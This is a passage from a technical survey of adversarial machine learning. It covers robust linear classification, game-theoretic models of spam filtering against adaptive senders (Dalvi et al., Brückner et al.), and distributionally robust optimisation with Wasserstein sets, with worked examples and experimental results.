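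Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that is right 70% of the time. The model trained by taking turns had 100% accuracy on clean test data and 0% robust accuracy. The model from the reduced problem scored 70% on both, the most that the robust feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, with pixel changes of up to 64/255, the reduced problem gave about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with 20% for taking turns.

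But the learner in the turn-taking procedure trained for five gradient steps between attacks. With only one step per attack, the two methods did about equally well. Taking turns got worse as the number of steps grew, because the learner was optimising too thoroughly against an attack that was already out of date. Wherever the robust risk is smooth, its gradient equals that of the loss with the worst attack held fixed, so taking one small step per fresh attack is gradient descent on the robust risk. The algorithm of Maurya and colleagues avoids the problem for the same reason. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes exact best responses, which practical training only approximates.

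Alternation by itself does not cause the problem either. The specialised regression solver also alternates, between the weights and $\eta$, but both of its steps lower the same jointly convex function, whereas the learner and the adversary keep reversing each other's progress.

### Where linearity stops helping

Because the attack formula holds for any decreasing loss, the learner can also count robust errors exactly. They are the examples with $m\le\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, if a margin of zero counts as a mistake. Minimising that count is NP-hard even without an adversary, when the task is to find the *halfspace* (the set of inputs on one side of a hyperplane) with the fewest errors. In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that even if some halfspace classifies 99% of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that gets 51% right. The problem without an adversary is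 the case $\varepsilon=0$ of the robust problem, so the robust problem is at least as hard.

Linearity therefore solves the inner problem, but the outer problem also needs a convex surrogate loss. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error count, so a low robust hinge loss guarantees few robust errors. But minimising it may not minimise the errors, because a few badly mislabelled examples can have such large hinge losses that the minimiser gets many more examples wrong than the best halfspace would. If some halfspace classifies all the data correctly even under attack, the learner can instead look for weights with $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\ge 1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for every $i$, which is a convex problem.

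In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019), Pranjal Awasthi, Abhratanu Dutta and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan study classifiers whose score is a polynomial in the features. To keep computation efficient, they let the learner lose a factor of $\gamma$ in the radius. If some classifier of the given degree is robust at radius $\varepsilon$, the learner only has to find one that is robust at radius $\varepsilon/\gamma$. For degree 1, the linear case, their algorithm achieves $\gamma=1$, with no loss in radius.

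For degree 2 and above, they prove that with $\gamma=1$ it is computationally hard even to find a classifier with a constant error rate below 1/4. For degree 2, the problem remains hard after giving up some of the radius, as long as $\gamma$ grows more slowly than a certain power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

With a linear score, the adversary can choose the direction of change for each feature separately. A score of degree 2 contains products such as $x_1x_2$, so the best direction for one feature depends on how the adversary changes the others. If every feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$, finding the worst attack includes well-known NP-hard problems as special cases. This difficulty depends on the shape of the perturbation set, because the maximum of a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball can be computed in polynomial time, even when the function is not concave.

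## Spam filtering when the two sides' interests are not exact opposites

A spammer will keep changing a message as long as delivery is worth more than the effort of disguising it, so the changes need not stay inside a ball of fixed radius. The email provider also cares about legitimate mail that the filter blocks by mistake, which doesn't matter to the spammer. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) included both facts in an early game between a classifier and its adversary.

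In the experiments, the spammer earns 20 for each spam message that gets through, minus the cost of the changes. The provider earns 1 for every message it sorts correctly and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail and gains nothing when the provider blocks it, so the two utilities are not opposites.

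### The cheapest disguise is a knapsack problem

The filter is *naive Bayes*. It estimates from training data how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the features as independent within each class. The odds that a message is spam are then a product with one factor per feature, and their logarithm, the *log-odds*, is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}.$$

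Suppose the word "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. It contributes $\log 10\approx 2.3$ to the log-odds of spam when it is present and $\log(0.80/0.98)\approx-0.2$ when it is absent. Deleting it therefore lowers the log-odds by 2.5, whatever else the message contains.

The provider blocks a message when blocking has the higher expected utility. If blocking a legitimate message loses 10 units of utility, the odds of spam must exceed a threshold of 5.5. If it loses 1,000 units, the threshold rises to 500, which makes the filter easier to evade. The *gap* of a blocked message is the amount by which its log-odds of being spam exceed the logarithm of the threshold. The spammer has to close this gap with the smallest possible loss of utility.

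Let $g_{iv}$ be the drop in log-odds from changing feature $i$ to the value $v$, and $c_{iv}$ the cost. The variable $z_{iv}$ is 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise solves

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{i,v}c_{iv}z_{iv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,v}g_{iv}z_{iv}\ge\text{gap},\qquad \sum_v z_{iv}\le 1\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad z_{iv}\in\{0,1\}.$$

This is an integer programme, a linear programme whose variables must be whole numbers. The spammer solves it and sends the disguised message if the minimum cost is below 20.

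The problem contains the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker picks items to maximise their total value under a weight limit. The spammer can start with every change made and choose which ones to undo. Undoing a change saves its cost (the item's value) but restores the log-odds it removed (the item's weight), and the total restored can't exceed the amount by which all the changes together overshoot the gap. Any knapsack problem can take this form, so finding the lowest-cost disguise is NP-hard.

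The problem is hard, even though the score is linear, because a word is either in the message or not. If the spammer could instead make any change within a norm ball, the worst attack would have a formula. Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.0 and the spammer has three possible changes.

| Change | Drop in log-odds | Drop in units of 0.5 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete "free" | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
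| Add "meeting" | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Add "agenda" | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The gap is 6 units. Deleting "free" gives the largest drop per unit of cost, but it leaves the spammer one unit short, and a second change brings the total cost to 7. Adding the other two words instead closes the gap at a cost of 6. If the spammer could make a third of a change for a third of the cost, ranking the changes by drop per unit of cost would find the lowest-cost solution. The spammer would delete "free" and add a third of "meeting", for a total cost of 5.

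Rounding the log-odds to whole units makes *dynamic programming* possible, which means solving small versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. Let $M(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of a drop of at least $w$ units using only the first $i$ changes. The spammer either skips change $i$ or makes it, so

$$M(i,w)=\min\big\{M(i-1,w),\ \ c_i+M(i-1,w-g_i)\big\}.$$

The cost is zero once $w\le 0$, and infinite if $w$ is positive and no changes are left. The example gives this table:

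| Changes available | $w=1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "free" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |
| "free", "meeting" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| "free", "meeting", "agenda" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The last entry is the smaller of 7 (without "agenda") and $3+3$ (with it).

The running time is at most proportional to the gap in units times the total number of feature values. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the time is not polynomial in the input's length. Rounding ten times more finely makes the table ten times larger but adds only three or four binary digits to each number in the input. The answer is only as exact as the rounding, although the spammer can round as finely as it likes.

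Dalvi and colleagues also give a test that often makes the search unnecessary. In the example, no change closes more than 1.25 units of the gap per unit of cost, so closing the full gap of 6 costs at least 4.8. A spammer who earns less than 4.8 from a delivered message doesn't need to search.

Only one of the three scenarios in the experiments is the hard case, a real knapsack problem. Of the other two, one has the spammer add words and the other has it replace words with synonyms. Each change costs 1 in both, so it is optimal to start with the changes that reduce the log-odds most. In the hard scenario, the cost of an added word depends on its length, and the spammer's computation took about 500 milliseconds per email, against less than 5 in the other two. The budget in that scenario is just 200 characters, so a table indexed by cost instead of log-odds would give the exact answer without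 rounding.

### The provider's reply

The provider then adapts by estimating how likely a spammer is to send each message $x'$ that arrives. This likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$. There are far too many of these to list, so Dalvi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the sum. In practice they use the lower bound, which counts only the originals that differ from $x'$ in a single feature.

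They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed this many of the 481:

| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter | Adapted filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 | 94 |
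| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adapted filter did as well as if there had been no attack. In the two word-adding scenarios, it blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

These results are favourable to the provider because the simulated spammer attacks the ordinary filter without knowing that the provider has adapted, while the provider knows exactly which rule the spammer follows. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding scenario, the adapted filter still beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled and the provider's utility alternated between two values. Innocent-looking words that the spammer adds in one round become common in spam, so the next filter counts them as suspicious. The spammer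 then drops them, and they look innocent again. Linear models show the same kind of cycle when each player responds only to the other's last move.

An equilibrium would end the cycle. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that the game always has a Nash equilibrium if turning one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible, and that this equilibrium can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omit the proof for lack of space. The result has little practical use, because 1,000 words that can each be present or absent give $2^{1000}$ possible messages, and both players would need to know the probability of each.

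They judged equilibria intractable to compute for general costs. A filter assigns a decision to each of the $2^n$ possible messages, so there are $2^{2^n}$ filters. The best algorithms they knew for general-sum games take time exponential in the number of moves, so finding an equilibrium would take time triply exponential in $n$. They also doubted that equilibria were the right target, because playing an equilibrium strategy means assuming that the opponent plays optimally.

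The count includes every possible rule as a separate move. A learner restricted to linear models instead chooses a vector of weights, and if the adversary's changes are also continuous, we can use calculus instead of listing every move.

### When both sides move at once

Brückner and colleagues used this approach, with the two cost functions $C_L$ and $C_A$ introduced at the start. In their email game, a positive score $f(x)$ means "block". The learner uses the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The other player represents all senders, honest and dishonest. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{f(x)})$ for every message, because every sender wants their message delivered, plus a penalty on the squared distance between the original and the changed message.

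They prove that at least one equilibrium exists under three conditions:

- Both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score.
- Both penalties are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive number.
- Both sets of moves are non-empty, compact and convex.

Each player's objective function is then continuous, and convex in that player's own move, so a standard theorem applies. The hinge loss fails the first condition because it has a kink, so Brückner and colleagues replaced the kink with a piece of a cosine curve for the *Nash support vector machine*. The third condition rules out features that record only whether a word is present or absent, so these features must be allowed to take fractional values, which also removes the source of the knapsack problem. Brückner and colleagues expect this relaxation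 to make the filter more defensive than is ideal, though less so than a worst-case filter.

To make the equilibrium unique, so that the players cannot aim for different ones, they add three more conditions:

- The two losses have equal curvature, $\ell_L''=\ell_A''$, at every score and for both labels.
- The penalty weights satisfy $\rho_L\rho_A>\tau^2\sum_i a_ib_i/(\lambda_L\lambda_A)$. Here $\tau$ is the largest possible value of $|\ell_L'+\ell_A'|/2$, and $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties.
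- Either the players weight every example equally ($a_i=b_i$), or the cost of changing one message does not depend on how the adversary changes the others.

A game with one message and one feature shows where the first two come from. The filter has a single weight $w$, and the adversary changes the feature from $x_0$ to $x$. The learner minimises $\ell_L(wx)+\tfrac12\rho_Lw^2$, and the adversary minimises $\ell_A(wx)+\tfrac12\rho_A(x-x_0)^2$. The vector $g$ contains the derivative of each player's objective with respect to its own variable.

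At an equilibrium $u=(w,x)$, no permitted move lowers either player's cost, so $g(u)\cdot(u'-u)\ge0$ for every other point $u'$. If $u'$ were also an equilibrium, then $g(u')\cdot(u-u')\ge0$, and adding the two inequalities would give $(g(u)-g(u'))\cdot(u-u')\le 0$. So a game has at most one equilibrium if this product is positive for every pair of distinct points. J. Ben Rosen established this criterion in 1965. The criterion is met if the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $g$ is *positive definite*, meaning that $v^\top Jv>0$ for every nonzero $v$.

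With equal curvature $\ell''$, the small game gives

$$v^\top Jv=\ell''\,(v_1x+v_2w)^2+\rho_Lv_1^2+(\ell_L'+\ell_A')\,v_1v_2+\rho_Av_2^2.$$

Equal curvature lets the loss terms combine into a square, which can't be negative. The other three terms have a positive sum for every nonzero $v$ exactly when $\rho_L\rho_A>\big((\ell_L'+\ell_A')/2\big)^2$, which is the second condition. The third condition matters only with several messages. If the two players weight messages differently, the proof must rescale the adversary's slopes message by message to form the squares. This rescaling could spoil the contribution of the adversary's penalty, unless the penalty separates into one term per message.

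Equal curvature is a restrictive condition, because two functions with the same second derivative differ only by a straight line. In the email game, the two losses are identical for legitimate mail, while for spam the senders' loss equals the learner's loss plus the score. With equal weights on all examples, $\rho_L\rho_A\ge1$ is sufficient. This bound comes from the legitimate mail, where both slopes have the same sign and $\tau$ can approach 1. For spam, the corresponding number never exceeds 1/2. The stronger penalties are therefore needed where the players' interests agree. Players who share a goal may still have several ways of reaching it and fail to choose the same one.

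An earlier version of the theorem, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, had a faulty proof. It split $J$ into two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum. Christian Kanzow noticed that this does not follow. A simple counterexample is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

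Both eigenvalues of each matrix on the left are 1, but the sum has eigenvalues 12 and $-8$. Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that a matrix is positive definite unless it is symmetric. The first matrix, for example, gives $v^\top Jv=-8$ for $v=(1,-1)$. The proof in the 2012 paper, which Kanzow joined as a co-author, splits $J$ into three parts and works directly with $v^\top Jv$, where positive contributions from the parts have a positive sum.

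### The ordinary zero-sum game is not covered

When one side's loss is the negative of the other's, both can be convex only if they are linear, so the first existence condition fails for nonlinear losses. The first uniqueness condition also fails for them, because the two curvatures have opposite signs. The theorem therefore does not cover the most commonly studied version of the game.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, however. In the small game with opposite losses, the slopes cancel and

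$$v^\top Jv=(\rho_L+\ell''x^2)\,v_1^2+(\rho_A-\ell''w^2)\,v_2^2.$$

This is positive if $\rho_A>\ell''w^2$, so the zero-sum game also has a unique equilibrium if the adversary's penalty for changing the message is large enough. The penalty then outweighs the curvature of the loss and makes the adversary's problem convex. The same idea works against an adversary who shifts the entire data distribution. Without such a penalty, neither existence nor uniqueness follows from these arguments.

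### Computing the equilibrium

If each player follows the gradient of its own objective, the two can circle around an equilibrium or spiral away from it. Suppose the learner chooses $w$ to minimise $wx$ and the adversary chooses $x$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $(w,x)=(0,0)$. If both players start at $(1,0)$ and take a simultaneous gradient step of size 0.5, they move to $(1,0.5)$, which is further from the equilibrium.

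The *extragradient method* treats this step as a trial. It computes the slopes at the trial point, then uses them to take the real step from the original starting point. In the example, the real step leads to $(0.75,0.5)$, which reduces the distance to the equilibrium from 1 to 0.90. Brückner and colleagues use a version that chooses the step sizes automatically and projects each player's move back into its permitted set. This version converges to the unique equilibrium when their conditions hold.

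A second method computes how much the players could lower their losses by deviating and reduces that amount to zero. It needs few steps but solves several optimisation problems at each one, whereas the extragradient method often takes thousands of steps, each with little computation. Neither method was clearly faster when the two were compared, and the second took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

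Both methods always found the same equilibrium from different starting points when $\rho_L\rho_A$ satisfied the bound, and also when it was as low as a quarter of the required minimum. The bound therefore seems somewhat stricter than necessary, but when the product was smaller still, some runs did not converge or ended at different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues then trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails and tested them against a sender who plays the equilibrium. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

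| Email collection | Ordinary logistic regression, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Nash version, no attack | Nash version, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash version was better on all four collections under attack, and slightly worse without an attack. But the adversary in this test behaved exactly as the model assumes, so a test on real mail is more informative. That test used mail that arrived after the training data, in 20 successive blocks for each collection. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of these 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary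 one in 65 and significantly worse in 2.

The advantage was small on TREC 2007, presumably because its emails all date from a few months of 2007, which gave spammers little time to adapt. It also shrank as the training set grew. A provider with several thousand training emails may find the extra computing time isn't worth it.

The changes that senders make at equilibrium also look realistic. In the email provider's data, they added or deleted about 54 words per spam message but fewer than 2 per legitimate message, although they could change both in the model. This makes sense because honest senders have no reason to rewrite mail that already gets through.

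### Changing the order of play

A provider that releases its filter before spammers write their next campaign moves first. Brückner analyses this Stackelberg version, which he and Tobias Scheffer had published in 2011. The adversary's part of the problem becomes easy if its loss is convex and differentiable, the cost is the squared distance, and messages can move freely in feature space. The best reply then moves each message along the weight vector, to $x_i+t_iw$, where the number $t_i$ solves

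$$t_i+\frac{n\,b_i}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top x_i+t_i\|w\|_2^2\big)=0.$$

The left side increases with $t_i$, so the equation has exactly one solution, which repeated halving of an interval finds. The adversary's problem in thousands of dimensions reduces to one equation in one unknown for each message.

The learner's problem is still difficult because it has to choose $w$ and all the $t_i$ together, subject to these equations, and this problem is generally not convex. Brückner uses sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler approximations. This method finds a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but a better one may exist. In his spam experiments, the filters trained this way beat the existing methods in most cases.

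The equation also shows how leading differs from moving simultaneously. Suppose the adversary's loss is just the score and every weight $b_i$ is $1/n$. Then $t_i=-1/\rho_A$ for every message, and the attack lowers each score by $\|w\|_2^2/\rho_A$. A learner who leads accounts for the larger changes that a larger $w$ will provoke, while one who moves simultaneously treats the changed messages as fixed and so counts only half of the marginal damage from increasing $w$.

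Moving first cannot leave the learner worse off here. It could always commit to its equilibrium weights from the simultaneous game, and since the adversary has only one best reply to them, the learner would get the same result as in that game.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reverse the order of moves. The adversary first chooses a transformation of the "bad" class, and the learner then retrains its classifier on the transformed data. They use this order because providers constantly adjust their filters after seeing new attacks. The learner then has an ordinary learning problem, since the data no longer change in response to its classifier. The difficulty moves to the adversary, who has to predict the retrained classifier for every transformation it considers.

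They have no exact method for this. They estimate the adversary's profit from random samples and search for the best transformation with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. The search can approach the global optimum if the probability of accepting worse solutions falls slowly enough, but it needs thousands of evaluations.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also remark that if the utilities are exact opposites, their solution corresponds to the minimax solution from robust classification. This is true only when the order of play does not matter. When the adversary moves first, the value is a max-min, which can be lower than the min-max value when the learner must commit first, as in the two-filter game.

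A game in which each side has private interests can sometimes be rewritten as one in which their interests are exactly opposed. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) turns the private interests into constraints. The learner must classify at least a given share of the negative class correctly, and the adversary must keep the mean squared change to the data below a fixed limit. Within these constraints, the learner maximises the probability of detecting a positive case and the adversary maximises the probability of a miss. These probabilities add up to 1, so the game has a constant sum and is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

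Farokhi assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution and that the adversary applies a linear transformation and can add Gaussian noise. The score of a disguised case is then Gaussian too, and the chance of detection depends only on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. He can therefore write each player's best reply as a convex problem. His algorithm moves each player part of the way towards its best reply, in ever smaller steps.

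Farokhi cites a theorem on best replies and the constant sum to support his claim of convergence to an equilibrium. A constant sum is not enough by itself, because the two-filter game has a constant sum but no pure equilibrium. The claim must therefore also depend on the shape of the payoffs, which he examines only for each player separately.

He tested the method on the health records of 70,000 people, imagining a life insurance applicant who forges records to hide heart disease.

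| Situation | Healthy people classified correctly | Heart disease missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 90% | 20% |
| Adversary attacks the original classifier | 90% | 98% |
| Equilibrium | 91% | 63% |

Under attack, the equilibrium classifier performs much better than the original, but it still misses nearly two thirds of the cases. To catch more, the insurer would have to accept more false alarms.

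### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Brückner and colleagues find worst-case training too pessimistic for spam. For example, a blank message would get past almost any filter but would sell nothing. A learner whose perturbation set includes blank messages will still guard against them, perhaps by blocking short legitimate emails. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues say more cautiously that the minimax approach "could be too pessimistic in some cases". They give the example of online lending, where making an application look sound costs a borrower money.

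In Brückner's Stackelberg game the adversary chooses only among its best replies, while in the worst-case game it can choose any permitted change. The learner's maximum loss over the smaller set can't be higher. If the learner knows the adversary's objective, it can therefore guarantee a loss no higher than in the worst-case game, and often lower.

But the learner rarely knows those costs. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all the other's parameters. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, but think a rough guess is usually possible. The experiments of Brückner and colleagues suggest that even guessing is hard. They tried to choose the adversary's penalty weight $\rho_A$ by testing on more recent emails, but it made almost no difference to performance there, although it did matter on later mail. They eventually fixed it at 8 for one method and 2 for the other. If the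 assumed costs are wrong, the real spammer may choose a change that the model excludes, and the lower guarantee no longer holds.

The worst-case approach also requires a guess, about the size of the perturbation set, but its guarantee does not depend on the adversary's goal. It is therefore safer when a single missed attack would do great harm and the attacker's goal is unknown. Its pessimism is harder to justify for spam, where a missed message does little harm and blocking a business letter may do a lot.

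The most direct comparison in this literature favours the equilibrium models. Brückner and colleagues tested a worst-case support vector machine, trained against an adversary who deletes up to 25 words from each spam message. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than this method in 57 of the 80 comparisons and worse in 5. The worst-case method was also worse than the ordinary support vector machine in 30 comparisons and better in 20. But its adversary could only delete words, while the equilibrium adversary could also add them, as real spammers do. The worst-case method's poor results may therefore be due as much to this difference in permitted changes as to its pessimism.

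Sometimes the learner only needs to know that the adversary's penalty for altering its data is above some threshold, not its exact value. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated a classifier with one Gaussian attribute and varied how quickly the adversary's profit fell as it altered its data. The classifier's error rate was 0.2% without an attack. Once the rate of decline in profit reached 0.2, the adversary's equilibrium profit was close to zero, and at 0.7 the error rate was almost back to 0.2%. A lender can also raise the penalty, for instance by checking whether applicants own the homes they claim.

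## An adversary who shifts the whole distribution

In most of the games so far, the adversary altered inputs one at a time. In *distributionally robust optimisation* it chooses the probability distribution that future data will come from. The learner fixes a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions that it considers possible, and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

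The adversary may represent a real opponent, a change in the customers, or the risk that a small training sample is unrepresentative. The set it chooses from usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the inner problem of finding the worst one looks much harder than attacking a single input. Whether the learner can solve this problem depends mainly on how the learner describes the set.

### Knowing only means and covariances

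In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assume that the learner knows the mean and covariance matrix of each class's inputs. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The adversary may choose any distributions with these means and covariances. The learner wants the linear classifier with the lowest worst-case probability of error.

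Let the classes have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$. The score $w^\top x$ then has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}$ in the positive class and $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}$ in the negative class. If the mean score of a class lies $k$ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, the adversary can put at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of that class on the wrong side, counting points on the boundary as wrong. For $k=2$ this is one fifth, which the adversary achieves by placing a fifth of the probability exactly on the boundary and the rest half a standard deviation farther from the boundary than the mean.

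The best boundary gives both classes the same $k$, because otherwise the learner could shift it to help the class that is worse off. The distance between the two mean scores is then $k$ times the sum of the two standard deviations. Rescaling $w$ changes nothing, so the learner can set that distance to 1 and minimise the sum:

$$\min_w\ \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1.$$

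Each square root is the Euclidean length of a linear function of $w$, so this is a *second-order cone programme*, a type of convex problem with fast standard solvers. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, the shorter conference version, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the solver's worst-case time as cubic in the number of features. They also show that the same classifier is optimal if both classes are Gaussian. Assuming Gaussian classes changes only the predicted error, which falls from 20% to about 2.3% at $k=2$.

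On five standard data sets, the linear version guaranteed accuracies between 31% and 84% and achieved between 74% and 97% on test data. The lowest guarantee is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The guarantees also assume that the estimated means and covariances are correct, although the 2002 paper includes a modification that allows for errors in them.

This adversary can give each class's distribution any shape but cannot move its mean. A spammer does roughly the opposite, shifting every message slightly in the same direction, and a different kind of set describes this behaviour better.

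### The cost of moving probability mass

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability mass, as if levelling one heap of earth to build another. Moving a unit of probability from point $z$ to point $z'$ costs $c(z,z')$, often the distance between them. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much mass goes from each point to each other point, and

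$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big],$$

where the minimum is over plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$. The learner usually starts from the training data, with probability $1/n$ on each example, and lets the adversary choose any distribution within distance $\rho$.

With 100 examples and $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can move every input by 0.1. It can also leave 99 of them alone and move one by 10, or split an example and move only part of its probability. Of these, only the first option is open to an adversary who must keep each input within its own ball of radius 0.1. This restriction corresponds to the type-$\infty$ variant of the Wasserstein distance, which limits the longest move instead of the average one (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*).

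For logistic regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, solved the game with the average limit exactly. In their version, moving an example costs $\|x-x'\|$, plus $\kappa$ if the adversary also flips the label. With margins $m_i=y_iw^\top x_i$, the learner's problem can be written as

$$\min_{w,\ \lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\max(0,\ m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big].$$

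The variable $\lambda$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of transport. As with the hinge loss, moving an input by a distance $t$ raises the loss by at most $t\|w\|_*$, so the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs when $\lambda \ge \|w\|_*$. Flipping a label raises the loss by $m_i$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda\kappa$, so the adversary flips the labels to which the model assigns the highest probability. The problem is convex, and solving it with 1,000 examples took 9.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

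If flipping a label is infinitely expensive, the last term vanishes and the best price is $\lambda=\|w\|_*$. What remains is

$$\min_w\ \rho\,\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-m_i}),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with a dual-norm penalty. The equivalence is exact when labels are fixed, the cost is the norm itself (not its square, say) and inputs may move anywhere. Unlike the similar result for support vector machines, it doesn't need data that no hyperplane separates. The adversary can send a sliver of probability very far to the wrong side, where the slope of the logistic loss is almost 1, and so gets nearly the full $\rho\|w\|_*$ whatever the data.

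In the earlier example with weights $(2,-1)$, an adversary who could move each entry by 0.2 raised the logistic loss to 0.51. An adversary with the same radius who can split the probability mass raises it to 0.91. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues nevertheless prefer a finite $\kappa$, because fixed labels imply that the features determine the label and that nobody records it wrongly.

They also prove that, for a suitable radius $\rho$, the set contains the true distribution with high probability if extreme inputs are rare enough. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true expected loss. But for large samples the required $\rho$ shrinks only like $n^{-1/p}$ with $p$ features. With ten features, halving $\rho$ takes about 1,000 times as much data, so learners often choose $\rho$ by cross-validation.

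Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show more generally that such problems reduce to finite convex programmes, often linear ones, under assumptions they call mild. Neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions because their losses are not convex.

### A penalty in place of the limit

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a way to keep the inner problem solvable for some neural networks. They give up the fixed radius and charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ for transport. Writing $z=(x,y)$ for an example and $\hat P_n$ for the training data, the adversary solves

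$$\max_P\ \Big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma\,W(P,\hat P_n)\Big\}.$$

A transport plan specifies where the mass of each training example goes, and both the loss and the cost are averages over the plan. Without a shared budget, the best destination for one example doesn't depend on the others. The maximum therefore equals

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i),\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

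The search over all distributions has become $n$ separate searches, each over a single input. For a fixed radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss equals the minimum of $\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$ over all $\gamma\ge0$, by a related duality result.

The remaining maximisation can still have many local peaks, but it has only one if the loss is smooth enough relative to the penalty. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction. If the cost is half the squared distance, the penalty $\gamma c$ has curvature $\gamma$ in every direction, so subtracting it from the loss leaves a function that curves downwards at a rate of at least $\gamma-L$. When $\gamma>L$, this function is *strongly concave*, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent reduces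 the distance to that peak by a constant factor at each step.

In one dimension, let the loss be $z^2/2$, so that $L=1$, and let the training input be 3. With $\gamma=4$ the adversary maximises

$$\frac{z^2}{2}-4\cdot\frac{(z-3)^2}{2}.$$

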